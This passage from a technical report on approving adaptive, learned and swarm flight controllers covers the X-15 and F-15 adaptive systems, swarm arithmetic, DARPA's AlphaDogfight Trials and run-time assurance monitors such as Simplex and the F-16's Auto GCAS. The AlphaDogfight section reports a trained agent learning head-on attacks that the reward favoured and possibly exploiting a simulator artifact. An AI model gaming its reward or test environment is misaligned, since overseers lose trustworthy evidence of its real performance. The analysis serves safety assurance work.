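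Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky argue in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the controller played a larger part in the accident. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control, while their own adaptive controller, which accounted for actuator limits, recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

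This claim is too strong. The 80% loss was an assumption, and the simulation did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. The new controller was also designed with this accident in mind, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle faults nobody has thought of. Still, the simulation makes it plausible that a better adaptive law would have coped with a fault of this kind.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one to have killed crew aboard an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That probably reflects how few crewed vehicles have had one. NASA did not give up on adaptive control. Its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive system for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, that borrows concepts from the X-15's.

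### NASA and Boeing's F-15

The Intelligent Flight Control System programme ran from 1999 to 2009. In its first phase, neural networks estimated how the aircraft responded to its controls, and a conventional controller was meant to use the estimates. The first flights used pre-trained networks. FlightGlobal reported 15 flights at speeds from Mach 0.6 to 1.2. In 2003, a network updated the estimates in flight, but the flight controls didn't use the updates. Emami and colleagues note that the aircraft was therefore not yet flying under adaptive control.

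The second phase began flying in 2006 with the network and learning law described above. NASA tested it against two kinds of simulated damage. In the first, the software moved the canards (small surfaces ahead of the wing) to make the aircraft less stable, and the networks generally improved pitch control significantly. In the second, the software locked the left stabilator. Pitch control mostly improved again, but one of the two pilots experienced pilot-induced oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and add to its motion.

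Engineers then revised the controller and flew it again. Lower Cooper-Harper ratings are better:

| With the left stabilator jammed | No adaptation | Original network | Revised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot rating, close formation | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Largest roll-rate error, banking from side to side | 14° per second | About the same or worse | 7° per second |

One cause of the trouble resembled the drifting gain. Burken and colleagues explain that one of the network's inputs was the output of the feedback term, which the engineers calculated from the same error as the learning signal. This input and the learning signal usually had the same sign, so the weight on the input tended to grow in one direction only. The network's commands also reached the flight computer four or five frames (about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds) late. This delay produced errors that no weight could remove, and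 those errors made the weight grow further.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll oscillation to a different pair of weights. One weight fed the roll command into the pitch correction, which reduced the unwanted pitching but made the roll response irregular. Changing the second, in the roll network, would have restored a normal response, but the network's dead zone prevented this. The engineers had set the dead zone's threshold at 120% of the errors observed in simulated manoeuvres, and the roll errors in formation flight stayed below it even during the oscillation.

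To find this out, they set the weights to their recorded values in a linear model and varied them one at a time, which was possible because the network was small and easy to inspect. Opacity therefore doesn't explain why engineers failed to predict what the controller would do with a pilot in the loop. They could read every weight and knew exactly how each one would change.

The pilot's flying also affected what the network learned. In formation, the pilot unknowingly moved the stick diagonally to stop the damaged aircraft from rolling. Suppose each roll command is exactly half the pitch command, and the aircraft needs a correction equal to the pitch command. Weights of 1 on pitch and 0 on roll provide it, but so do weights of 0 on pitch and 2 on roll. Both pairs give the same result until the pilot moves the stick straight to one side, when no correction is needed but the second pair produces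 one twice the size of the roll command.

This may help explain why the results varied so much. The three stabilator positions NASA tested changed the aircraft's dynamics in almost the same way, but the networks ended up with different weights on different flights. One pilot had oscillations in two of his three flights with adaptation, and the other had none. This is a serious difficulty for an approval authority, because the same damage to the same aircraft can produce a different controller each time.

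Pilots adapt as well. One pilot rated fine tracking 5 on his first flight with the jammed stabilator and no network, and 3 on a later flight with the same failure. With so few flights, practice may account for some of the network's apparent effect.

The revised controller dropped the troublesome input, used a single dead zone for each axis and added weight decay. It also learned more slowly during vigorous manoeuvres, according to the rule

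Ĝ = G / (1 + B_aᵀ·R·B_a)

where R sets how much each input counts. With one input and R equal to 1, an input of 3 cuts the learning rate to a tenth. These changes clearly helped, but Burken and colleagues tested them mostly at one speed and altitude, and they caution that a definitive rating would need more data. The results show that engineers could fix the faults they had found on this aircraft, which is much less than showing that no others remained.

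### Simpler laws, and what authorities accept

The F-15 retired in January 2009. Emami and colleagues explain that concerns about complexity and unpredictable behaviour led NASA to look for simpler adaptive laws in its next programme, Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control, so that engineers could verify them to the standard for safety-critical systems. Less, a NASA test pilot, describes completed flight tests of adaptive control on a full-scale F-18, again motivated by damage and control-surface failures.

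A simpler controller is easier to check because learning can produce fewer versions of it. Dividing each of the F-15's 23 weights into ten levels gives 10²³ combinations, while two adjustable gains divided the same way give 100. But a controller with two gains can compensate for fewer kinds of damage. It might compensate for a surface that has lost half its effect but be unable to cancel the roll from a jammed stabilator.

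Engineers could also cap every weight and ask whether the aircraft is stable for every permitted combination, without having to predict which one the controller will learn. With 23 weights, each at its upper or lower limit, there are about 8.4 million combinations, which a computer could check in under two and a half hours at 1,000 a second. This would leave out combinations between the limits and the effect of weights that change quickly. Tight caps also reduce the benefit of adaptation. On the F-15, one pitch weight regularly reached its limit, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes thought a higher limit might have improved the tracking.

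Short flights reduce the risk as well. Engineers had flight-tested an adaptive autopilot on guided munitions by 2006, according to a paper that Burken and colleagues cite. A bomb that falls for 40 seconds would land before the gain in the earlier example reached its limit, but on an uncrewed jet flying a four-hour mission, a gain has much more time to drift slowly.

Freezing a reinforcement-learned controller after training avoids the problem. Designers can simulate jammed control surfaces and missing parts during training so that the frozen controller copes with many kinds of damage. It will probably do worse on damage unlike anything in the simulator, which is what online learning is meant to handle.

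The British military and European civil guidance both favour frozen controllers for now. Neither determines what other air forces may accept, and a service could approve a learning controller for its own aircraft without announcing it. But approving unrestricted online learning would go well beyond what NASA allowed on the F-15, where engineers capped the weights and the main flight computers enforced limits and ran safety monitors.

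## Emergent behaviour in swarms and trained agents

A frozen controller doesn't change in flight, but it may still behave in ways that nobody specified. Several aircraft that each follow a few local rules can form a group pattern that appears nowhere in their code. A single agent (a program that observes a situation and acts on it) can also discover tactics in training that its designers never wrote down. Both are emergent behaviour. A reviewer has to run the group to find surprises in it, while for a trained agent the reviewer should examine the reward and the simulator as well as the finished network.

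### Three flocking rules

Clough, the engineer who explained the Autonomous Control Levels, writes in *UAV Swarming?* (2002) that fish can form a school by following three rules, none of which describes a school. Each fish heads towards the centre of the group, lines up with its neighbours and avoids hitting them.

A programmer could write the first and third rules for aircraft like this:

pull towards the others = a × (distance to their average position)

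push away from each neighbour = b / (distance to that neighbour)

Two aircraft settle at the distance *d* where a·d = b/d, so d = √(b/a). If b/a is 2,500 square metres, *d* is 50 metres. The lining-up rule damps their motion so that they stay at that distance.

With three aircraft in a triangle, each is 0.87d from the average position of the other two, whose pushes add up to 1.73b/d. The pull and the pushes now balance at d² = 2b/a, so the aircraft settle 71 metres apart. Four aircraft form a pyramid with edges of 87 metres. The spacing grows because each extra neighbour adds a push, while the pull depends only on the neighbours' average position.

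Suppose a negative requirement sets a minimum separation of 60 metres, and groups of three and four aircraft pass every test. Then an enemy shoots down one aircraft in a group of three, and the two survivors move to within 50 metres of each other. If the programmer had added up the pulls instead of averaging them, the spacing would have been 50 metres in groups of two, three and four, and the first test would have exposed the problem. A reviewer can work out the spacing on paper for four aircraft, but for fifty aircraft that each sense only their nearest neighbours, simulation is the practical method.

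### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known example of a trained agent finding its own tactics in air combat comes from a competition run in 2019 and 2020 for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA wanted to know whether software could learn to dogfight (fight another aircraft at close range). *AlphaDogfight Trials*, by DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), describes the competition's design. Their employer, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), built the simulator and ran the events. Eight teams took part, ranging from small companies to Lockheed Martin.

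Two simulated F-16s fought one against one. The scoring rules appear in Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, an account of Lockheed Martin's entry. An aircraft scored by pointing its nose at the opponent, within a cone two degrees wide, from a distance *d* of 500 to 3,000 feet. The simulator fired no bullets. It simply reduced the opponent's health at a rate of

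(3000 − d) / 2500 per second

This is 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it flew below 1,000 feet. If both aircraft survived for five minutes, the fight was a draw.

APL supplied practice opponents of increasing skill, from the simplest, which flew straight and level, to the most advanced, which had trained by self-play. In self-play, the newest version of an agent learns by fighting stored copies of its predecessors, without a human showing it how to fly. The program picks skilled opponents more often than weak ones. Once the new version wins often enough, it joins the store and the next version starts training.

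The finals took place online over three days in August 2020. The teams fought APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second. The last day went as follows:

| Match | Kills |
|---|---|
| Semi-final: Lockheed Martin against PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Semi-final: Heron Systems against Aurora Flight Sciences | 17–2 |
| Final: Heron Systems against Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems against a human F-16 pilot | 5–0 |

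The pilot, call sign Banger, had graduated from the US Air Force's weapons instructor course and flew with a virtual-reality headset. He never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. In the fifth fight he survived the first passes by manoeuvring hard out of the agent's plane of flight, but he still lost.

### Why the winner attacked head-on

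Heron's agent usually turned straight towards its opponent, scored as the two aircraft approached each other, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, and that it had 213 kills and 16 losses against other software.

Human pilots may not practise this. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), the training rules in force at the time, required attackers to stop any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect inside 9,000 feet. Aspect is the angle from the target's tail, so a head-on attack has an aspect of 180 degrees. The rules also set a minimum separation of 500 feet for most air-to-air training. Both rules remain in the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022). A training guide for naval jet pilots, the U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, states that "head-on guns are prohibited".

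The scoring zone extended only to 3,000 feet, so every head-on score in the trials would have broken the Air Force rule. If each aircraft flew at 750 feet per second, the two would cross the zone in 1.7 seconds and collide a third of a second later. The agent could issue about 16 commands in that time, while a pilot would hardly have begun to react.

These are peacetime training rules, so breaking them doesn't show that the tactic would be wrong in war. A head-on pass might be a reasonable risk for an expendable uncrewed jet. But an aircraft that destroys its opponent at such close range may fly into the wreckage, which the scoring rules didn't account for. As Pope and colleagues describe them, the rules also didn't penalise near misses.

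Lockheed's entry shows how a reward can lead to such a tactic. It had three separately trained controllers and a fourth network that chose between them ten times a second. One controller earned reward for getting behind its opponent, and it learned to do that. For the other two, the designers replaced this part of the reward with one for pointing the nose at the opponent from any direction, and both learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Nobody programmed a head-on attack, but the reward explains it well enough, so emergent behaviour can be quite easy to understand once someone has seen it.

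DeMay and colleagues warn that extra rewards for supposedly good behaviour often encourage behaviour the designers didn't intend. Such rewards also keep the agent from finding the best tactics, because the designers have already supplied part of the answer. If designers instead penalise any gun attack beyond 135 degrees, an agent might learn to attack at 134 degrees, which is nearly as dangerous. A pilot who understands the reason for the rule probably wouldn't attack at that angle either.

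The 5–0 score is weak evidence about real combat. The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and health of its opponent. At 2,000 feet the scoring cone is only about 70 feet wide, so a 40-foot sideways error in the measured position could spoil the aim. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that a DARPA commentator credited the agent with "superhuman aiming ability" but said the trials were in no way definitive. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, on the agent's success in "this limited environment". The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) reports that Javorsek also thought the agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" of the simulation. If so, its advantage would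 disappear in a real aircraft.

Another finding from the trials matters more for approval, because it suggests that a controller may need new tests when the aircraft gets a new computer, even if the network's weights stay the same. Lockheed's engineers ran identical networks with identical inputs on two types of graphics processor, and the outputs differed by about one part in a million. At 50 commands a second, these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. A difference that doubled every 0.2 seconds, for example, would be about a million times larger after four seconds. The engineers suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and they retrained the networks with rounded-off inputs and commands.

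### Clough's case for swarms, and against them

Clough informally defines swarming as getting "small cheap dumb things" to do the job of an expensive smart one. His formal definition requires individuals that sense only their surroundings and react to them, so that a group behaviour emerges from their interactions. By this definition, a thousand aircraft following a central plan would not be a swarm.

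He lists four attractions of swarms. A swarm needs no central commander, so the enemy has no single headquarters or radio link to destroy. It tolerates faults and differences among its members, and it keeps working as aircraft join or drop out. It also needs less code, because no program has to hold a plan or a model of the whole mission.

The saving on code was a serious consideration in 2002. By Clough's figures, the software that managed an aircraft's flight had grown over 20 years from 100,000 lines at about $200 each to 400,000 lines at $500 each. He expected autonomous aircraft to need up to 4.5 million lines at $600 each, or $2.7 billion. But the saving may be smaller than it appears, because a group with less code to review can require far more testing.

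The drawbacks are largely the other side of the attractions:

- **Probabilistic results.** An operator can know how likely a swarm is to finish within an hour, but not when it will finish.
- **Non-deterministic execution.** Nobody can say which aircraft will find the target or how each will contribute. This can be true even if every aircraft runs deterministic code.
- **Possible chaos.** A small change in conditions may cause a huge change in what the group does.
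- **Design by trial and error.** Engineers guess some rules, watch them fail in simulation and adjust them. Clough's group hoped that a computer could do much of this through simulated evolution.

Clough adds that how well a design works depends on its environment. A swarm that searches well over desert may do badly with the same rules among hills that block its sensors. The flocking example shows that even the number of surviving aircraft can matter.

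To work out what swarms are good for, Clough contrasts them with teams, whose members have a plan and know each other's roles:

| | Swarm | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Reacts to events | Predicts them |
| Members | Nearly all alike | Specialists |
| Communication | Simple messages to everyone | Detailed messages to particular members |
| Results | Probabilistic | Deterministic |
| Loss of one member | Matters little | May ruin the task |
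| Efficiency | Low | High |

A team can be more efficient than a swarm because its members don't repeat each other's work. A swarm wastes effort but survives losses. Clough cites research suggesting that ants are productive only 40% of the time, and he doubts that engineers can remove the waste from a swarm without losing the robustness.

The table contrasts teams and swarms too sharply for modern aircraft, which could fly to an area as a team and then search it as a swarm. Teams are also less deterministic than it suggests, since a team's plan can fail when a sensor does. But the table is useful for choosing tasks. If nobody knows where a missile launcher is, random searching by many cheap aircraft works well. A swarm can also wander over an area to deter enemy crews from switching on their radars. Swarms are poorly suited to a strike in which one aircraft has to jam a radar exactly 20 seconds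 before another passes it, because the aircraft must keep to a schedule.

### How many aircraft a swarm needs

If a swarm's results are probabilistic, a commander can raise the chance of success by sending more aircraft. Clough suggests choosing a deadline and adding aircraft until the probability of success by then reaches, say, 99.9%. He gives no worked figures, so that number is invented.

Suppose each aircraft has a probability *p* of finding the target before the deadline, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* aircraft finds it is

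P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1, ten aircraft succeed about 65% of the time and 29 aircraft about 95%. A 99.9% success rate requires 66 aircraft, because 0.9⁶⁶ is just under 0.001.

The weak point is the word "independently". All 66 aircraft probably carry the same software and navigate by the same satellites. If some shared fault, such as jamming, disables every one of them on a fraction *q* of missions, then

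P = (1 − q)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

With *q* at 5%, the 66 aircraft succeed 94.9% of the time. Doubling the swarm to 132 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, and no number of aircraft can raise the success rate above 95%. To reach 99.9%, the engineers have to reduce the probability of the shared fault. If they cut it to 0.05%, 73 aircraft are enough.

Testers could easily miss a shared fault, because on a range without jamming the swarm would perform just as the first formula predicts. A requirement for 99.9% success therefore also needs a metric for how often one cause disables the whole group, and separate tests to measure it.

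By the same arithmetic, adding aircraft makes the positive requirement (find the target) easier to meet but the negative requirement (attack nothing else) harder. If each of the 66 aircraft has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of attacking the wrong vehicle, the chance that at least one does so is 6.4%. If the errors instead share a single cause, a wrong attack happens on only one mission in 1,000, but all 66 aircraft may make it on that mission.

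The formula also does not hold for every size of swarm. Clough reports experiments in which a group behaviour broke down below a minimum number of members, and others in which extra members got in each other's way. Engineers had no theory for predicting either limit, so they had to find both by trial.

### Proof within a stated probability

The argument for restricting emergent behaviour is that authorities approve a system by checking it against its specification, which doesn't cover emergent behaviour. Reading the system's rules doesn't reveal such behaviour, and tests reveal it only for the group sizes, opponents and surroundings that the testers tried. On this view, swarms and self-taught tactics shouldn't be used for tasks in which an unforeseen action could kill friendly troops or bystanders.

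Clough accepts most of the premises. He writes that nobody can say what a swarm will do, only what it does most of the time. But he attributes the problem to verification methods, which assume a deterministic system. He wants authorities to accept evidence that a swarm is reliable within a stated margin. He says the swarm should be "just good enough", and that everyone should admit it has some chance of doing something unplanned and harmful.

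This is less revolutionary than Clough claims, because authorities already accept a stated probability of disaster, as in NATO's target for uncrewed aircraft. The change would be to rely on measured probabilities for nearly all the evidence, instead of getting much of it from code reviews and traces. Measuring those probabilities takes many flights. Showing with 95% confidence that a swarm attacks something forbidden in fewer than one release in 1,000 takes about 3,000 releases without such an attack. With 66 aircraft in each release, that is 198,000 flights. Most would have to be simulated, and a flaw in the simulator could distort the results, as may have happened with some of the AlphaDogfight agent's victories.

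An enemy can also make a measured probability worthless. For example, Clough suggests marking friendly troops with a signal that makes the swarm leave them alone, but an enemy who copied the signal would be safe too.

Another option is to release the swarm only into a "kill box", a bounded area where, as Clough puts it, the users don't care what it attacks. He considers this possible but too limiting. His objection is understandable because troops move, and enemy vehicles tend to stay near roads and towns that other people use.

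The kill box is still the more convincing of the two answers, because it replaces a hard question about the swarm with easier ones about the area. People have to establish that nobody else is inside, and that the aircraft stay inside. If aircraft flying at 50 metres per second lose their navigation and take 100 seconds to bring down, they can travel 5 kilometres, so the box needs an empty margin at least that wide. This may be practical over open sea. On land, the users would still have to avoid attacking hospitals and surrendering soldiers, so a box that allows any target is probably rare.

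Clough also proposed asking an operator before each attack, but he expected that a swarm among many targets might overwhelm both the operators and the radio links.

### Human formations are emergent too

A reasonable objection to restricting emergent behaviour is that air forces already rely on it. Clough points out that a V formation can arise from four rules: follow the leader, fly off either wing, hold your altitude and don't hit your neighbours. Every dogfight between two human pilots also takes a course that nobody planned, so a rule that disqualified systems for emergence alone would disqualify human pilots too.

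The objection is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it doesn't show that software following the same rules is equally safe. Clough's own group tried to build formation flying from local rules, partly to reduce the amount of code. The designer thought the rules covered everything, but the behaviour in the first simulations was very different from what the group expected. Factors that nobody had predicted affected the behaviour, and the engineers had to remove the problems by trial and error. Human pilots can work from four short rules because they know a great deal that the rules leave out, such as not to turn across a neighbour's nose.

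Air forces also restrict human pilots. U.S. Air Force training rules allow at most eight aircraft in one visual engagement and ban dogfights between three separate sides. They also limit how close aircraft may come to each other. When a dangerous situation develops, a call of "knock it off" requires everyone to stop manoeuvring, separate and acknowledge in turn.

Engineers could impose the same limits on a swarm, though the stop command is harder to copy. A swarm like the one Clough describes doesn't need long-range radio or confirmation that a message arrived. He asks what might emerge if an operator sent new rules and only part of the swarm received them. A stop command could also reach only part of the swarm. If half the aircraft freeze their positions while the other half keep flocking around them, collisions may become more likely than before the command. The stop command therefore needs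 its own tests with some receivers switched off.

### Proving something about a whole group

Formal methods can reduce testing. In model checking, a program explores every state that a simplified model of the group can reach. But if each of 20 drones can be in one of ten states, such as searching or returning home, the group has 10²⁰ possible states, too many to explore.

If the drones are interchangeable, though, the program only has to count how many are in each state, which leaves about 10 million combinations. Checking every group size up to 20, so that the result still holds after losses, raises the total to about 30 million, which is easily manageable.

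A model that only counts drones treats them as interchangeable, which conflicts with one of the reasons for using swarms. Clough thinks that swarms are robust partly because their members' sensors differ slightly. With identical sensors, every drone might switch from searching to attacking at the same instant, while small differences spread the change out. But drones that differ aren't fully interchangeable, so the count no longer describes them exactly. The model also leaves out exact positions, so it can't show that two survivors settle 50 metres apart.

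Proofs about learned controllers get harder as aircraft are added. The ACAS Xu networks take five inputs for one intruder. Each further aircraft would add four (its distance, its speed and two angles), so a network that tracks nine others would need 37. In the 2026 verification competition, proofs over regions of states involved at most six inputs. A proof about a group must also include a vehicle model for each aircraft, and vehicle models caused most of the overestimation in *Closing the Loop*.

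A promising way around this is to prove a property of each aircraft separately that makes the whole group safe. The choice of property matters, because there are some that no software can guarantee. For example, an aircraft between two others that are 100 metres apart cannot stay at least 60 metres from both.

Altitude separation, which human pilots already use, is a better property to prove. U.S. Air Force rules assign opposing aircraft separate blocks of altitude, normally at least 1,000 feet apart, until the pilots can see each other. As long as each aircraft stays in its own block, they can't collide, whatever pattern emerges. Engineers could prove that each aircraft will stay in its block by checking one aircraft at a time, and if all the aircraft are identical, a single proof covers them all.

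However, 66 aircraft stacked 1,000 feet apart would need 65,000 feet of sky. Small drones could use thinner layers, but then they could not climb or dive past each other, which would remove much of the benefit of a swarm. The Air Force rules also warn pilots not to rely on altitude blocks once anyone starts to manoeuvre by sight, which is when the aircraft begin to react to one another.

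## Run-time assurance around an untrusted controller

In run-time assurance, a complex controller flies the aircraft, and a much simpler program takes over when the aircraft is about to break a limit, such as leaving its altitude block. This is the main way engineers deal with opacity and emergence, because they only have to prove that the simple program will keep the aircraft within the limit. In principle, it works the same way whether a neural network, a swarm rule or a human pilot is flying.

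### The Simplex architecture

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace run-time assurance to the Simplex architecture, which control engineers proposed in 1998. The architecture has four parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a monitor, a switch and a simple recovery controller.

The monitor can't just wait until the aircraft breaks a limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a wingman that must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. At 31 metres it is obeying the rule, but it may be closing too fast to turn away in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether a recovery is still possible, and one common design repeats these steps many times a second:

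1. The complex controller calculates a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would be a moment later if it carried out that command.
3. Starting from that predicted position and speed, the monitor simulates the recovery manoeuvre.
4. If the simulated aircraft stays within its limits and ends in a safe state, the switch passes the command on.
5. Otherwise the switch sends the recovery controller's command instead.

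The proof assumes that the aircraft starts in a state from which the recovery works. The switch passes a command only if the recovery will still work afterwards, so the aircraft can always recover. This holds however the complex controller chooses its commands.

The recovery has to end somewhere the aircraft can stay. A helicopter can stop and hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs something like a circle in clear air. If the recovery program can't find a new safe path, the aircraft can follow the last one that passed the check, so the program doesn't have to succeed every time.

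Designers also have to decide when to return control to the untrusted controller. If the switch returns control as soon as the danger passes, a controller that keeps commanding a dive will make the aircraft alternate rapidly between dive and recovery commands. Some designs therefore continue the recovery until the aircraft meets a separate condition, such as being on a path clear of the ground.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

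ASTM published the first standard for run-time assurance in uncrewed aircraft in 2017. The current edition is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is aimed at civil approval, but nothing in the design is specific to civil aircraft.

The standard adds an input manager, which checks data before the other parts use them. For example, if the measured altitude drops by 500 metres in a second while the measured sink rate is 10 metres per second, at least one reading is wrong. The monitor then compares the aircraft's or controller's behaviour with a trigger threshold. If the behaviour crosses it, the monitor selects a recovery function and the switch connects that function. The threshold lies inside the real safety limit. Crossing the threshold is expected, but crossing the limit counts as a failure of the whole arrangement.

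Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain that the monitor, switch and recovery function need the same level of assurance that the complex controller would have needed without them. If a failure of the controller could destroy the aircraft, these parts need level A evidence, with full tracing and coverage. This is feasible because the parts are small and conventional.

The complex controller also needs a working monitor and recovery at every point where it is allowed to fly. Designers have to fill any gap or prohibit flight there. A recovery that needs a speed of at least 100 metres per second, for instance, can't protect a landing.

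According to ASTM, run-time assurance lets developers upgrade the complex controller after certification with little change to the approval. It largely avoids the problem that retraining makes old flight hours obsolete, because the evidence about the monitor doesn't depend on the network's weights.

### How low is too low?

Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 100 metres per second. The recovery takes 0.5 seconds to begin and then produces a net upward acceleration of 40 m/s², about what a 5 g pull gives once gravity has taken its share. The height needed is

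vτ + v² / (2a) = 100 × 0.5 + 100² / (2 × 40) = 50 + 125 = 175 metres

where *v* is the sink rate, *τ* the delay and *a* the acceleration. Doubling the sink rate to 200 metres per second raises this to 600 metres, because the second term grows with the square of the speed. An aircraft flying upside down also has to roll upright first. If that takes another 1.5 seconds, the first aircraft needs 325 metres.

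The monitor also needs a margin for errors in the terrain map and in the measured height, but a large margin causes needless interventions. Suppose the aircraft practises dive attacks, and its controller starts to pull up at 260 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 30 metres. Suppose the height error has a standard deviation of 10 metres, and that both the pull-up height and the height error follow a bell curve. The aircraft would hit the ground only if the pull-up began below 125 metres, which almost never happens.

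| Margin | Monitor intervenes at | Interventions in 1,000 dives | Recoveries in which the height error exceeds the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 200 m | 23 | 62 in 10,000 |
| 37 m | 212 m | 55 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 75 m | 250 m | 369 | Practically none |

Nearly all these interventions are needless, because the aircraft was not going to crash. With the 75-metre margin, it would abandon more than a third of its attacks. A better terrain map would help more than a better margin, because it lets the designers reduce both kinds of error at once.

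### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch leaves commands alone until the last moment and then replaces them completely. Control barrier functions intervene more gradually. They start from a function *h* that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. In the dive, leaving out the delay, *h* is the spare height:

h = z − v² / 80

where *z* is the height above the ground. The rule is that *h* may not shrink too fast:

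h′ ≥ −αh

The constant *α* sets how early the rule starts to matter. With *α* equal to 1 per second, an aircraft with 50 metres to spare may not lose that spare height faster than 50 metres per second. For an upward acceleration *u*, h′ is −v(1 − u/40), so the rule becomes

u ≥ 40(1 − h/v)

At a sink rate of 100 metres per second, the rule allows the aircraft to continue its dive at a height of 225 metres. At 175 metres it requires an upward acceleration of at least 20 m/s², and at 125 metres it requires the full 40 m/s². A small optimisation program picks the permitted command closest to the one the controller issued by minimising (u − u_desired)². At 175 metres, it would raise a command of 5 m/s² to 20 and leave a command of 30 unchanged.

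The barrier method changes each command as little as the rule allows, but it starts changing commands earlier than a switch would. Hobbs and colleagues compared the two in a simple simulation of a vehicle approaching an obstacle and found the barrier method slightly more cautious.

Finding *h* is the hard part. The formula above works because the example involves only height and sink rate. A real aircraft also has a bank angle, a speed, a load limit and hills around it, and there may be no simple formula for its safe states. Engineers can then derive the barrier rule from recoveries simulated during flight, as in the Simplex steps. This needs more computing power, and the predictions become less accurate further into the future.

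### The F-16's ground-avoidance system

The best evidence that run-time assurance works in military aircraft comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16. It compares the path of a simulated recovery with a digital terrain map. If the path meets the terrain, Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

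Its developers put its requirements in a surprising order:

1. **Do no harm.** The recovery must not damage the aircraft, injure the pilot or make the aircraft uncontrollable. The system stays off during refuelling, at very low speed and when a subsystem it relies on has failed.
2. **Do not impede.** It must not activate during a landing, and the pilot can choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying or turn the system off.
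3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions comes last because pilots won't use a system that gets in their way. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out when an automatic recovery would get in the way, engineers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and recover when they became uncomfortable. The engineers concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't bother an alert pilot if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because the pilot would already have pulled up.

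Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes almost three decades of research by the company, NASA and the Air Force, including flight tests on an F-16D from 2009. The 416th Flight Test Squadron tested the F-16 system (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). The Air Force began installing it in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months.

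The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. Lockheed Martin counts one more of each. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher. In May 2026, Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* reported that the Air Force was expanding and upgrading the system on the F-16, but it gave no new test results.

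These rescues show that a simple automatic recovery can work in a fighter and that pilots will accept it. They are weaker evidence about learned controllers. Auto GCAS can disengage when a sensor fails because a trained pilot is still flying. If an untrusted controller were flying, disengaging would remove the protection when the aircraft needed it. Designers would probably have to give collision prevention a higher priority and find another safe response to failed sensors. Refuelling and landing would also need their own monitors.

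The 1.5-second criterion doesn't carry over well either. At a sink rate of 100 metres per second, 1.5 seconds is 150 metres, so a recovery starting below 325 metres wouldn't bother a pilot. A monitor set near that height would interrupt the dive-attack controller that pulls up at 260 metres on almost every dive.

### The arithmetic of rescue

If the monitor covers every way of crashing, the rate of losses is the rate at which the controller needs rescuing multiplied by the chance that a rescue fails. Suppose the controller needs rescuing once per 100 hours and one rescue in 10,000 fails:

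1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000 per hour

Run-time assurance can meet a target of one loss per million hours with a controller that, on its own, might crash every few days of continuous flying.

This division also makes the evidence much easier to collect. About 300 flight hours without a rescue would show with 95% confidence that the controller needs fewer than one per 100 hours. Showing that fewer than one rescue in 10,000 fails takes about 30,000 rescues without a failure, but testers can trigger rescues deliberately. At 12 an hour, that is 2,500 flight hours, many of which could be simulated. Testing the whole aircraft without the division would take three million hours. After retraining, the developers might need to repeat only the 300 hours, as long as the new controller needs rescue in much the same situations as the old one.

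The F-16's record doesn't come close to establishing a failure rate of one in 10,000. Twelve successes in twelve attempts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%, and a count of saves leaves out any failures. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. That rate is excellent for pilots, who rarely need the system, but it would be far too low for a controller that needed rescuing every 100 hours, because a monitor that missed 2% of those cases would let the aircraft crash once per 5,000 hours on average.

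### Where the arithmetic fails

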